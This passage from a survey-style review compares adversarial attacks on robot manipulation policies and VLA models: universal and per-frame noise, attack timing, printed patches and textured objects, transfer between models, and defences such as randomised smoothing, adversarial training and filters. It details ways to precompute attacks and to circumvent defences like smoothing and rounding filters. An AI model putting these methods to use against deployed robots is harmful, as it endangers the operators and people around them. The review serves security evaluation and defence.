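Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested a mild form of this problem on Pong. They computed new noise for every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing new noise for every frame, with a budget of only 0.001. But their noise was never more than nine frames old, and most of a Pong screen doesn't change. They also didn't test a delay between computing the noise and first applying it.

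Wang and colleagues attack DreamerV3 with noise built from 32 prepared patterns. They argue that neighbouring frames produce similar gradients because the encoder's response changes smoothly with the image, so noise computed for one frame might still work on later ones. They also say that searching among the patterns is about ten times faster than ordinary PGD because it adjusts 32 numbers instead of 12,288. That explanation is incomplete, since each step still computes the gradient for every pixel before reducing it to 32 numbers.

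The closest evidence from robot manipulation comes from Li and colleagues' white-box attack on world-action models. The attack computed noise only on the first image of each run, and that noise did much more damage than random noise. Noise computed once can therefore remain harmful later in a run, but the study doesn't show how much more damage recomputing it would have done.

### Computing the noise in advance

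A universal perturbation removes the deadline because the attacker does all the optimisation beforehand. Tekgul and Marchal's patterns for Pong took 11 to 138 seconds to prepare, but adding one to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds. They tested policies trained with three algorithms on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. With a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels, their universal patterns completely destroyed the performance of all but one policy, which was trained on Freeway. With a budget of 0.004, about one grey level, the stronger of their two new methods cut the return by more than half in every experiment.

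Universal noise also avoids a problem with policies that read several recent frames together, as many do. If an online attacker waits for the full set before computing the noise, the robot has already stored the earlier frames. In the cube-lifting task, for example, DP-Attacker perturbs the two latest frames from each camera, but an attacker working at the camera can't go back and change the older one. They would have to intercept the complete set just before it enters the network, or write to the robot's memory. Tekgul and Marchal rule out such write access because an attacker who had it could overwrite the observations and wouldn't need adversarial noise.

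An attacker with a universal perturbation can add it to each frame as it arrives. Chen and colleagues prepared different patterns for the older and newer frames, so the attacker would need to know whether a frame will be used as an older or a newer one. Tekgul and Marchal's simplest version uses the same pattern for every frame, so the attacker doesn't need this information.

The price is usually a weaker attack. On Jin and colleagues' surgical robot, for example, universal noise did much less damage than PGD computed for each image. But an online attacker who has time for only a few gradient steps may not find the best noise for each image. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a budget of 24/255, the fixed pattern beat all four ordinary per-image attacks on two of three tasks:

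| Task | Reward lost, fixed pattern | Reward lost, per-image attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking | 23% | 2–19% |
| Crafter | 30% | 10–20% |
| Pong | 14% | 10–67% |

These averages come from only five episodes each, so small differences mean little. The Pong result is surprisingly weak, given that Tekgul and Marchal cut a different Pong policy's score from the maximum to the minimum with about a tenth of the budget. How well a fixed pattern works evidently depends heavily on the policy, and perhaps on how the attacker computes the pattern.

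A fixed pattern also limits the choice of target, though the attacker can prepare several. CopyCAT, a 2020 method described in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), computes one pattern for each action in a game. The attacker can then choose the agent's next action by switching patterns, without further optimisation. A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, so an attacker couldn't prepare a pattern for each, but could prepare one for each direction of movement, much as *SteerTrace* pushes one component of the action. To drive the gripper into a particular object, the attacker would still have to watch the scene and switch patterns at the right moments.

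Zhang and colleagues contrast their 0.06-second gradient steps with UADA, a patch attack that needed about 15 hours on an H100 to make one patch for LIBERO's Spatial suite. The difference matters to a developer who wants to test many models quickly. An attacker, however, spends the 15 hours only once, and the finished patch needs no computation while the robot runs. At 0.36 seconds per image, Zhang and colleagues' attack would take 15 hours to perturb 150,000 images, or about two hours of robot operation at 20 images per second.

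### Does the attacker need to alter every image?

A policy that executes eight actions per query uses only a few of the frames its cameras record, perhaps one or two in every eight, and the attacker needs to alter only those. The attacker may also be able to skip some queries, because a wrong action does more harm at some moments than others. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way matters little while the ball is at the far end of the screen.

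Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned this into a rule. The attacker acts only if

probability of the policy's favourite action − probability of its least favourite ≥ β

Suppose the threshold β is 0.5. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.7 and "down" 0.1, the difference of 0.6 exceeds β, so the attacker adds noise that favours "down". If the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.32, the choice probably matters little, so the attacker does nothing. Across five Atari games, this rule reduced the reward as much as attacking every step did, with a quarter as many attacks.

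Kos and Song instead used the policy's value function, which estimates future reward. They attacked only when the estimate was high, meaning the player was close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbed frames per game and was very effective. Perturbing every tenth frame took about 125 but did little damage.

These rules don't carry over directly to visuomotor robot policies. A policy trained by copying people often has no value function, and a diffusion policy doesn't give probabilities for a short list of actions. An attacker might instead use visible events, such as the gripper closing on an object, to time the attack. Attacking fewer images reduces the total computation but doesn't allow more time to compute the perturbation for each chosen image. Selective timing therefore suits a universal perturbation best, because the attacker can switch it on immediately.

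Steering a policy to a chosen outcome takes more computation than making it fail. In another attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker predicts future video frames and searches 2,000 candidate action sequences for one that leads to a chosen state. The attacker then perturbs the image to cause the first action and plans again from the new state. This succeeded more than 70% of the time, but if the game couldn't pause, the attacker would have to finish planning between two of the policy's decisions.

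### Does the harm last after the noise stops?

Wu and colleagues showed that two seconds of interference can be enough to make a robot fail its task. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT, which executes actions in chunks of eight, with a digital patch covering 5% of each camera image. They then removed the patch and let the same policy continue with clean images. They counted the two seconds from when the patch first clearly affected the actions.

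Three comparisons helped separate the effect of the attack from that of ordinary disturbance. One used a patch with random content. In the other two, the policy saw clean images, but the team added errors as large as the attack's to its actions, either in a new random direction for each chunk or in one random direction throughout. The table gives the percentage of runs on LIBERO's Long suite that still succeeded after the disturbance ended.

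| Time after onset | Computed patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9 | 97.4 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds | 36.2 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 95.7 |

Without disturbance, all matched runs succeeded with the same number of steps left. On the Goal suite, 39.3% of runs recovered after two seconds of the computed patch, versus 85% to 93% in the three comparisons.

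Errors in one direction were barely more harmful than errors in changing directions, which casts some doubt on the idea that attacks succeed mainly by pushing the robot the same way every time. But a random direction may often be irrelevant to the task, whereas the patch may push the arm where it does the most harm. Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause.

The harm was also not necessarily permanent. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so some might have succeeded with more time. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that robots resumed their trained behaviour as soon as an overlay disappeared. Even after a policy starts responding normally to clean images again, it can still be too far from its goal to finish in time.

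Wu and colleagues tested a patch in simulation, so they don't show how long the effects of full-image noise last. Those effects probably also outlast the attack, because the policy has to continue from wherever the attack left the arm and the objects, whichever kind of noise was used. An attacker with a universal perturbation might then need to apply it only briefly, which would also leave fewer altered images to find.

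### Robots with several cameras

An attacker who wants to alter every view needs access to every camera stream, or to a point where the streams merge. Chen and colleagues assumed such access and computed separate noise for each camera. One backward pass through the policy gives the gradients for all its input images, so the attacker doesn't need to run a separate attack for each camera. However, the streams must stay synchronised, because the attacker computes the noise for a particular combination of views.

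Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks that leave some cameras clean. In the simple linear model from the first section, altering only one of two equally important cameras halves the effect on the action. A real policy may depend much more on one view than another, and the more important view may change during a task. For example, a side camera might matter most while the arm approaches an object, and the wrist camera while it grasps the object.

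Having one clean camera does not reliably protect a policy. Tae and Lee's patch made π0 fail almost every task even though it altered only the wrist-camera image. But the patch was not limited to faint changes, so faint noise in one camera's image might do much less.

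## Are patches and adversarial objects the more realistic threat?

A printed patch or textured object reaches the policy through the robot's own camera, so the attacker has to get the object into view rather than break into the camera stream. For someone who can walk up to a robot or send it a parcel, that is much easier than adding noise to every frame. But most researchers compute the pattern from a policy's weights, and many published "patches" are edits to image data, which require the same access as full-image noise.

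### The same policies under a patch and under noise

Chen and colleagues attacked the same trained diffusion policies with a patch and with full-image noise. The patch covered about 5% of the image. For the test, they made it the surface of a thin box, 6 cm square, placed at random on the simulated table. Of their noise attacks, the untargeted universal perturbation is the closest match to the patch, because each is one fixed pattern that the attacker prepares from the training data.

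The table shows success rates in per cent, for the transformer and then the CNN, over 50 runs each.

| Task | No attack | Random patch | Computed patch | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 92 / 98 | 94 / 90 | 44 / 16 | 10 / 0 |
| Lift | 100 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 82 / 100 | 80 / 100 |
| Square | 92 / 94 | 54 / 80 | 34 / 72 | 4 / 62 |
| Toolhang | 86 / 80 | 12 / 56 | 2 / 48 | 0 / 0 |

The noise damaged all eight policies at least as much as the patch did. On the transformers, the gap was 34 points on Can and 30 on Square, but the two attacks were almost equally damaging on Lift and Toolhang.

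Much of the patch's damage came simply from putting an unfamiliar pattern on the table. On Toolhang, a patch of random noise cut the transformer's success rate from 86% to 12%, and optimising the pattern lowered it by only another ten points. On Square, the random patch accounted for 38 of the 58 points that the transformer lost. Can was the only task on which optimisation clearly caused most of the drop. Random noise over the whole image lowered these policies' success rates by at most ten points.

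The comparison is close but not perfect, because the noise entered every camera image exactly where the attacker intended, while the patch lay somewhere on the table and the cameras saw it from different angles. The gap therefore reflects both the difficulty of attacking through a scene and the smaller number of pixels the patch covers.

Chen and colleagues may also have stopped optimising the patch too early. Each step changed a patch pixel by 0.0001 of the range, so taking one from black to white needs 10,000 steps, while the noise needed only 300 to reach its limit. With ten passes over the data and 64 images per step, 10,000 steps would require a dataset of 64,000 images. If the datasets were much smaller than that, many patch pixels stayed near their random starting values, and a longer optimisation might have narrowed the gap.

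### Making a pattern that survives in the scene

A pattern computed for one exact position in the image may fail when the camera or the patch moves. Attackers deal with this by optimising over many random views at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

minimise the average of L(image showing patch p under transformation t) over p, with t drawn at random

L is the attack's loss, and t might shift, rotate or darken the patch. The pixels of p may take any value from black to white, so they are not limited by a small budget ε.

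A toy example with a two-pixel patch shows what the attacker gains and gives up. Suppose the policy's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1, and the attacker wants to increase it. The weights under the two pixels are +0.02 and −0.01 at position A, and −0.01 and +0.02 at position B.

| Patch | Effect at A | Effect at B |
|---|---|---|
| White, black (best for A alone) | +0.02 | −0.01 |
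| White, white (best on average) | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The averaged patch is half as strong at A, but it also works at B, where the first patch pushes the output the wrong way.

A patch is optimized only for the changes its designer simulated. Chen and colleagues shifted their patch by up to 40% of the image, rotated it by up to 45 degrees and slanted it, but did not vary its size or the lighting. Liu and colleagues calculated how a square patch on the table would look from each of two cameras, hid any part behind an object, and varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast.

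A camera on the robot's wrist causes a further problem, because the object grows in the image as the arm approaches, revealing fine detail where the camera first saw only coarse areas of colour. Lee and colleagues therefore optimised an object's texture for distant views first and gradually moved to closer ones. In simulation, this texture made the robot miss its goal in 82% of runs, compared with 75% when they mixed all distances from the start and 69% when they began with close views. Ordinary robot simulators don't provide gradients for an object's texture, so they drew the object with a separate renderer that does and pasted it into the simulator's image.

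### Flat patches and solid objects

A flat patch takes up less of the image when the camera views it from the side. At an angle φ from head-on, it covers about cos φ of its full area, which is half at 60 degrees and 17% at 80. A solid object covers a similar area from any side.

Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their policy steered a simulated gripper towards a soup can, using only a wrist camera. The adversarial object was a mustard bottle with a texture computed to draw the gripper towards it. For comparison, they optimised the texture on the top face of a thin block in the same way. They ran 500 episodes per condition, all from starting positions where the policy could succeed without an attack.

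| Viewing angle | Flat patch: missed goal | Flat patch: lured | Solid object: missed goal | Solid object: lured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77% | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| 30–40° | 65% | 46% | 74% | 64% |
| 60–70° | 49% | 15% | 55% | 40% |
| 70–90° | 44% | 11% | 57% | 34% |
| Average of all eight bands | 61% | 40% | 69% | 58% |

The flat patch and the solid object worked almost equally well when seen straight on. From steep angles, the patch still made the gripper miss the can in nearly half of the runs, but it rarely drew the gripper toward itself. The solid object also became less effective as the angle increased, but more gradually.

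The bottle's presence alone doesn't explain these results. When the team optimised its texture only to disturb the policy, not to lure the gripper, the robot missed its goal in just 15% of runs. The policy recovered once the bottle left the camera's view. Luring the gripper towards the bottle prevents this recovery by keeping the bottle in view.

The team then tested a printed cube and a printed cylinder on a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. They ran 30 trials with each object in each of two settings, which had different goals. The robot missed its goal in 73% and 77% of trials in the first setting and in 60% and 63% in the second. In simulation, the same objects had caused failure in 81% to 85% of trials. With 30 trials, a measured failure rate of 60% is compatible with true rates from about 42% to 75%.

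In these trials, the robot only had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target, which is much simpler than the manipulation tasks in the noise studies. The attack also weakened in harder conditions. The robot's failure rate fell to 57% and 50% in the two settings when other items hid 40–70% of the object, and to 50% in both under constantly changing light.

### What happened on other real robots

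*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first widely cited patch attack on a VLA. Its UADA method searches for a pattern that pushes each component of the action towards the end of its range furthest from the correct value. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without a patch, 28.3% with a patch of random noise and up to 100% with a computed one. Since the random patch did little harm, the computed pattern mattered.

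On a real UR10e arm with one fixed webcam, the same method had an attack success rate of just over 43% in 100 trials across three tasks. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the arm failed those tasks without the patch, so ordinary failures may account for some of the 43%.

A 2026 attack had more success on a real arm while using less information about the task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, the attacker sees only the first frames of a run, finds the image region to which OpenVLA pays most attention, and optimises a patch for that region. The patch shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bends the arm's path. In simulation, 81% of runs failed with patches made from the first 30 frames, and 59% failed with patches made from ten.

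For the physical test, the team printed an 18 cm square patch and mounted it on a stand, roughly facing the overhead camera. In 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%. On a second task, moving a toy tiger between bowls, it fell from 58% to 8%. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. However, the setup favored the attacker, because the patch faced a fixed camera and so avoided the loss of effectiveness at steep angles that Lee and colleagues measured.

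An attacker couldn't easily watch the start of a run and disrupt the rest. Computing the patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on an H100. At 20 actions per second, those frames last 1.5 seconds, and even the longest simulated task ends within 26 seconds. The attacker would have to print the patch and use it the next time the robot did the same task.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* tested a textured ball with a radius of 3 cm against π0 and RDT, another large VLA. In simulation, the ball appeared at random positions in a two-armed robot's workspace, in view of at least two of the robot's three cameras. On uncluttered tables, average success over 13 tasks fell by 32 percentage points for RDT and 40 for π0. With varied lighting and clutter, it fell to about 2% for both models, but neither had a success rate much above 35% in those conditions without the ball.

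On a real two-armed robot, the printed ball cut RDT's average success on five tasks from 43% to 18% and π0's from 60% to 28%. The 81% and 82% that the paper's text reports as falls are actually the shares of the simulated drop that carried over to the real robot.

The evidence that the ball's texture caused these failures is weak. The team reports no tests with a plain ball, which might also distract the policy or get in the arm's way. The optimisation may also have had little effect. It tests small random changes to the texture, which start at 0.01 of the pixel range and shrink by 5% at a time. If they shrink at every step, they are only a fifth of a grey level after 50 of the 500 steps, too small for an ordinary 8-bit camera to record.

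Liu and colleagues also printed their patches and say that both versions disrupted a real robot's work, but the main paper gives no success rates. The table lists the physical tests.

| Study | Object in the scene | Robot and trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Printed patch | UR10e, 100 trials | Attack success just over 43% |
| *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | 18 cm patch facing the camera | ROKAE arm, 50 per condition | Success 72% to 12%, and 58% to 8% |
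| Lee and colleagues | Textured cube or cylinder | Fetch, 30 per object and setting | Missed its goal in 60–77% of trials |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | Ball 6 cm across | Aloha, trials not stated | Success 43% to 18%, and 60% to 28% |
| Liu and colleagues | Printed patch | Real robot, details not in the main paper | Disruption, no figures |

The four tests with figures show that an object in the scene can make a real robot fail. None of them included the same object with a plain or random surface, so they can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of an unfamiliar object. Chen and colleagues' random patches suggest that an unfamiliar object alone can have a large effect. Jin and colleagues' telesurgery study, which fed digital noise to a real surgical robot, did include random noise as a control, and it made almost no difference. The physical evidence for patches is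 therefore more realistic in how the attack reaches the robot, but its controls are weaker.

### How much must the attacker know?

An attacker using a patch still has to know the policy. Chen and colleagues computed their patch and their universal noise from the same weights and training images. Lee and colleagues also designed their attacks with full access to a model, as did Wang and colleagues. The attacker who sees only the first frames of a run still needs the model's internal attention maps and gradients, even though the team calls this a "gray-box setting".

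Some patch designs need less access to the model. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use only the weights of the encoders that process the image and the instruction. Their patch changes the image features as much as possible and disrupts their match with the words of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues' full-image attack on OpenVLA needs about the same access, so full-image attacks can share this advantage.

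*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* optimised the texture of its adversarial ball without using the policy's weights, by estimating gradients from complete simulated runs. Each step took two runs with slightly different textures, so 500 steps for each of 26 combinations of model and task required 26,000 runs, not counting those without the ball. The optimisation took about a week on an A100 GPU. An attacker who can run the target policy that often in a simulator probably has a copy of it, and could then compute gradients directly.

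The best evidence that patches can work with little knowledge of the target policy comes from transfer between policies. Liu and colleagues optimised a patch on one world-action model, FastWAM, and used it unchanged on four other policies. They laid a 25 cm square under an object the robot had to handle. The simulator drew the square as part of the scene but let objects pass through it, so it couldn't physically obstruct the task. The table gives average success rates over 400 runs per condition for the patch optimised with relative RMS, one of the team's two distance measures. Relative RMS measures how far the patch moves the model's internal action features compared with their normal size.

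| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Patch computed on FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The optimised patch, designed on FastWAM, did far more harm than the random patch on all four other policies. On FastWAM, the random patch did just over half as much damage as the optimised one, but on the other policies most of the damage came from optimisation. The optimised patch even left π0 with a lower success rate than FastWAM.

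This is stronger transfer than Patil and colleagues found for full-image noise on Lift, where noise generated on other policies had no effect on a diffusion policy. The two results aren't a fair comparison of patches and noise, because the models, tasks and attack objectives all differ. The five policies also worked in the same simulated scenes, which helps any shared pattern transfer.

To test another kind of transfer, Wang and colleagues computed patches on the general version of OpenVLA, using recordings of real robots, and tried them on the versions trained for the four LIBERO suites. The strongest still made the model fail in every run. An attacker who downloads a public model might therefore disrupt a robot that runs an adapted version, at least if adaptation changes the model as little as it did here.

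### Many patches exist only in the image

Xu and colleagues argue that pixel-level noise is often impractical in the physical world because an attacker may be unable to change the pixels but could print a patch as a sticker. The argument is sound for a printed patch. In their formulation, however, the attacker replaces a block of pixels in the image, and they evaluated the attack on the simulated LIBERO tasks, so their results do not yet show that a printed patch works.

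The word "physical" can also mislead. Wang and colleagues label one set of results the physical setting because they designed those patches with recordings from real robots, but they measured the failure rates in simulation, with patches pasted into the image. The distinction matters because attacks caused 100% failure in simulation but had a success rate of about 43% on the real arm, although the tasks also differed.

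Unlike a printed patch, a digital patch stays in the same place in the image when the camera moves, always faces the lens, and keeps its exact colours under any light. Tae and Lee used digital patches to disable π0, and Wu and colleagues used them to disrupt OpenVLA-OFT. Both attacks required write access to the camera stream, so neither is more accessible than full-image noise.

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, by Yin and colleagues, depends most on that access, because the attacker switches between prepared overlays while the robot runs. Anyone able to insert those overlays could also add eight-level noise to the whole frame, so changing only part of the image does not make this attack more realistic.

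A printed pattern can't switch in this way. An attacker could in theory put a screen in the workspace, but Lee and colleagues consider that impractical for most manipulation robots. So the moment-to-moment control that makes the takeover attack so worrying comes from its access to the stream.

Moving a printed patch gives the attacker some control. Liu and colleagues tested six tasks in which the robot handles two objects in turn, placing their patch under the second object instead of the first. The five policies completed only 10 of 300 runs with one version of the patch and 7 with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failed runs, respectively, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. So the attacker could choose which part of the task failed without recomputing the patch, though only in simulation.

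### Where the patch lies and who sees it

A patch often has to lie where the robot is working to be effective, which is also where people are most likely to look. When Liu and colleagues moved a patch from under the object to the centre or lower corners of the table, FastWAM's success rate rose from 35% to between 76% and 85%. With a random pattern under the object, the success rate was 62%, lower than with the optimised pattern anywhere else they tried. π0 was more vulnerable to the moved patch, with 50% success when it lay in the centre.

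Size involves a similar compromise, because smaller objects attract less attention but also take up less of the camera's image. A 25 cm square is hard to overlook on a tabletop. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, balls with a radius of 1–2 cm were less effective than the 3 cm one, as was a 5 cm ball, because parts of it kept leaving the cameras' view. When only one camera could see the 3 cm ball, RDT's success on uncluttered tables fell by 16 points instead of 32.

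People can see a patch in the room and in recorded video, so an engineer investigating a failure may find it, remove it and see the robot recover. Full-image noise leaves nothing in the workspace to find. A patch also affects only one region of the image, and certified patch defences are based on this limit.

A visible attack can still go unrecognized. Lee and colleagues give the example of a malicious object that arrives in a shipment and deceives a warehouse robot. Warehouses are full of printed packaging, so a patterned box wouldn't look suspicious, and the sender wouldn't need access to the building or its network. But the pattern would have to work on that warehouse's policy from whatever angle its cameras see the box, and no published experiment has tested an attack under those conditions.

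Full-image perturbations may be a more realistic threat than patches or adversarial objects for a robot that handles only known parts in a fenced factory cell. A stranger can't easily leave an object on the table, but an attacker in another country might reach the camera software through a compromised maintenance laptop. Which attack is more realistic for a particular robot depends on whether outsiders can more easily reach its workspace or its data.

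## Which defences reduce the effect?

Researchers have proposed defences for robot policies but have tested few of them against noise on every pixel. Randomised smoothing, which they have tested this way, worked very well on one task and hardly at all on another.

### Averaging over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender runs the policy on many copies of the same image, each with different random noise, and combines the answers. Patil and colleagues used 100 copies and took the average:

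smoothed action = average of π(o + δ + ηᵢ) over i = 1 to 100

Here δ is the attacker's perturbation and each ηᵢ is random noise with standard deviation σ. In the linear model from the first section, averaging would not reduce the effect of δ, because only the random noise cancels out. Averaging can help a deep network if the attack depends on a precise pattern that the added noise disrupts.

The attacker used PGD with a budget of 0.0625. The table gives success rates in per cent (scores out of 100 for PushT), first without smoothing and then with it.

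| Policy | Lift, no attack | Lift, attacked | PushT, no attack | PushT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 100 / 100 | 48 / 52 | 74 / 74 | 8 / 8 |
| LSTM-GMM | 100 / 93 | 0 / 0 | 66 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| IBC | 95 / 80 | 21 / 50 | 68 / 67 | 38 / 50 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 / 100 | 25 / 98 | 88 / 84 | 23 / 24 |
| VQ-BET | 100 / 100 | 8 / 66 | 72 / 71 | 10 / 10 |

Smoothing almost completely restored the diffusion policy's performance on Lift but did not help on PushT. Patil and colleagues suggest that PushT often allows several good actions whose average can be a bad action. Suppose the robot can go round an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), while 0 takes it straight into the obstacle. If 60 copies give −1 and 40 give +1, the average is −0.2 and the robot hits the obstacle. A majority vote would have sent it left.

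The example shows a weakness of averaging, but it probably doesn't explain the PushT results. Averaging left and right would also do harm without an attack, yet smoothing lowered the diffusion policy's unattacked score by only four points. A diffusion policy may also alternate between good actions less than the explanation requires. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026), ten samples from one trained policy for the same observation all followed the same route.

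The difference may also come from the amount of smoothing noise. To preserve performance on clean images, Patil and colleagues set σ to 0.1 on Lift, well above the attacker's budget, but to only 0.05 on PushT, below the budget. Without a test of both tasks at the same σ, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the task.

They also tested smoothing only against PGD, which they call their strongest attack. But against the diffusion policy, their universal perturbation was stronger on both tasks and cut success on Lift to zero. A universal perturbation is also much easier to use on a moving robot, so the recovery to 98% doesn't show that smoothing protects against the more practical attack.

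Smoothing runs the policy 100 times for every decision. A diffusion policy with 100 denoising steps therefore makes 10,000 passes through its denoising network per decision instead of 100. Over 160 control steps, with eight actions per decision, the policy runs 2,000 times instead of 20. A graphics card can process many copies of a small policy's input at once, but this is much harder with a VLA that has billions of weights.

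### What the mathematical guarantee covers

For classifiers, smoothing comes with a proof, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019 and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies to models that score text. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer over the noisy copies. If that answer has probability p, no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change it:

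guaranteed length = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 99.9% becomes 3.09. With σ = 0.1, the guarantee covers perturbations with an L2 norm of up to about 0.31. If an attacker changes all 21,168 values of an 84-by-84-pixel colour image by 0.0625, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.0625 × √21,168, or about 9.1, which is 29 times the guaranteed limit. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation with a norm of 0.31 changes each value by only about half a grey level.

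The proof also requires a vote between distinct answers, which an average of continuous actions doesn't provide. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, avoid this problem by sorting a model's outputs into categories, such as a service robot's commands. They find that a guarantee can need 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual with little loss. Their method suits choosing between "stop" and "fetch the cup" better than controlling the exact path of a gripper.

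Smoothing can also lower performance when there is no attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that adding smoothing with σ = 0.1 to already trained path-finding policies cut their success rate without an attack to about 65%. The team used smoothing to measure how stable the policies were but deployed them without it.

Patil and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to defeat the smoothing. An attacker who knew about it could average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, much as patch designers average over camera angles. With 100 copies, each PGD step would take about 100 times as much computation, which matters for an online attack but much less for a universal perturbation prepared in advance.

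### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers attack the policy while it is still learning, so that it learns to act correctly anyway. Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues set out an influential version in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). Their attacker changes what the policy observes but not the world itself. Adapted to a policy that copies demonstrations, their approach adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L:

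minimise L(π(o), a) + κ × [largest D(π(o + δ), π(o)) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε] over the policy's weights

The penalty measures how far the worst allowed noise can move the action, and κ sets how much the penalty counts relative to copying the demonstration. If κ is too large, the policy can reduce the penalty by responding less to the image, including details it needs. Training is also slower because the developer has to repeat the search for harmful noise as the weights change. With ten PGD steps per example, training takes roughly 11 times as much compute.

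Xu and colleagues reduced this drawback by fine-tuning only OpenVLA's image encoder. They trained it to produce the same features for a patched image as the original encoder produces for the clean one, and to leave the features of clean images unchanged. They kept improving the patch during training and restarted it from random values every 1,000 rounds so that the encoder didn't adapt to a single pattern. The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites, calculated from their failure rates.

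| Image | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random patch | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Their own patch attack | 0% | 34.2% |
| UADA patch | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| UPA patch | 2.6% | 38.6% |

The defence reduced performance on clean images only slightly, and it helped against two attacks not used in training. It also almost completely removed the effect of a random patch. But under the attack used in training, the robot still failed about two-thirds of tasks, and 91% of those in the Long suite. The team doesn't make clear whether it recomputed the patches for the fine-tuned encoder, as an attacker who knew about the defence would.

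Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with random changes in colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In simulation, this raised success under their most effective spotlight attack from zero to 79%, 93% and 47% on the three task suites. It also lowered success under normal light by eight points on the suite of long tasks, a loss that ordinary tests can miss. The drop was less than two points on another suite, and success barely changed on the third.

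But the policy had learned to ignore colour. It still completed up to 90.5% of simulated tasks when the team turned its images grey. On the real arm, which had to choose between a red and a blue ball, policies trained with the defence succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials under normal light. SmolVLA without the defence succeeded in 78.8%, and a robot that always grasped a ball but chose at random would succeed in 50%.

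ChromaGuard varies the same properties except hue, so that red objects stay red. With this defence, SmolVLA chose and moved the correct ball in 95.0% of trials under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. A defence can therefore improve ordinary performance if it varies only properties the policy should ignore.

ChromaGuard draws its changes at random instead of searching for the worst ones. That is reasonable for four properties of an image, but random draws of 150,528 pixel values will almost never resemble computed noise. Training against full-image attacks would need the gradient search, which takes a lot of computation. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Watanabe and colleagues tested their policies against computed full-image noise.

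*RobustVLA* (2025) trains for more kinds of disturbance. It adds two losses to ordinary training. One penalises inconsistent outputs when inputs are altered, and the other is an adversarial loss on the policy's output that uses PGD. The evaluation covers 17 kinds of disturbance, including errors in the robot's actions and adversarial instructions. Success against those is not evidence that a policy would withstand faint noise computed for its camera images.

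### Cleaning the image

Filters are meant to remove the noise before the image reaches the policy. One simple filter stores each colour value with fewer levels. With 16 levels instead of 256, the allowed values are 0, 17, 34 and so on. If noise raises a pixel from 102 to 110, the filter rounds it back to 102. But if noise raises a pixel from 110 to 111, the filtered value jumps from 102 to 119, so the filter turns a change of 1 into a change of 17.

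An attacker who knows about the filter can look for pixels whose values are near the rounding boundaries. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which stops a simple gradient attack, but the attacker can leave the rounding out when computing the gradient and put it back when testing the result. Huang and colleagues used a similar method on Atari. Jin and colleagues tested JPEG compression on their surgical robot without adapting their noise to the compression.

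Feature squeezing detects attacks by running the model on the original image and a filtered, simplified copy, then raising an alarm if the answers differ too much. Wang and colleagues tested several detectors on VLAs and measured how reliably each gave attacked images a higher score than clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Feature squeezing averaged 0.90 to 0.93 against patch attacks on OpenVLA. On π0 it reached only 0.57 and 0.71 against two of the three patch attacks, but those two did little harm to π0, so there may have been less to detect. The team did not test feature squeezing against full-image noise.

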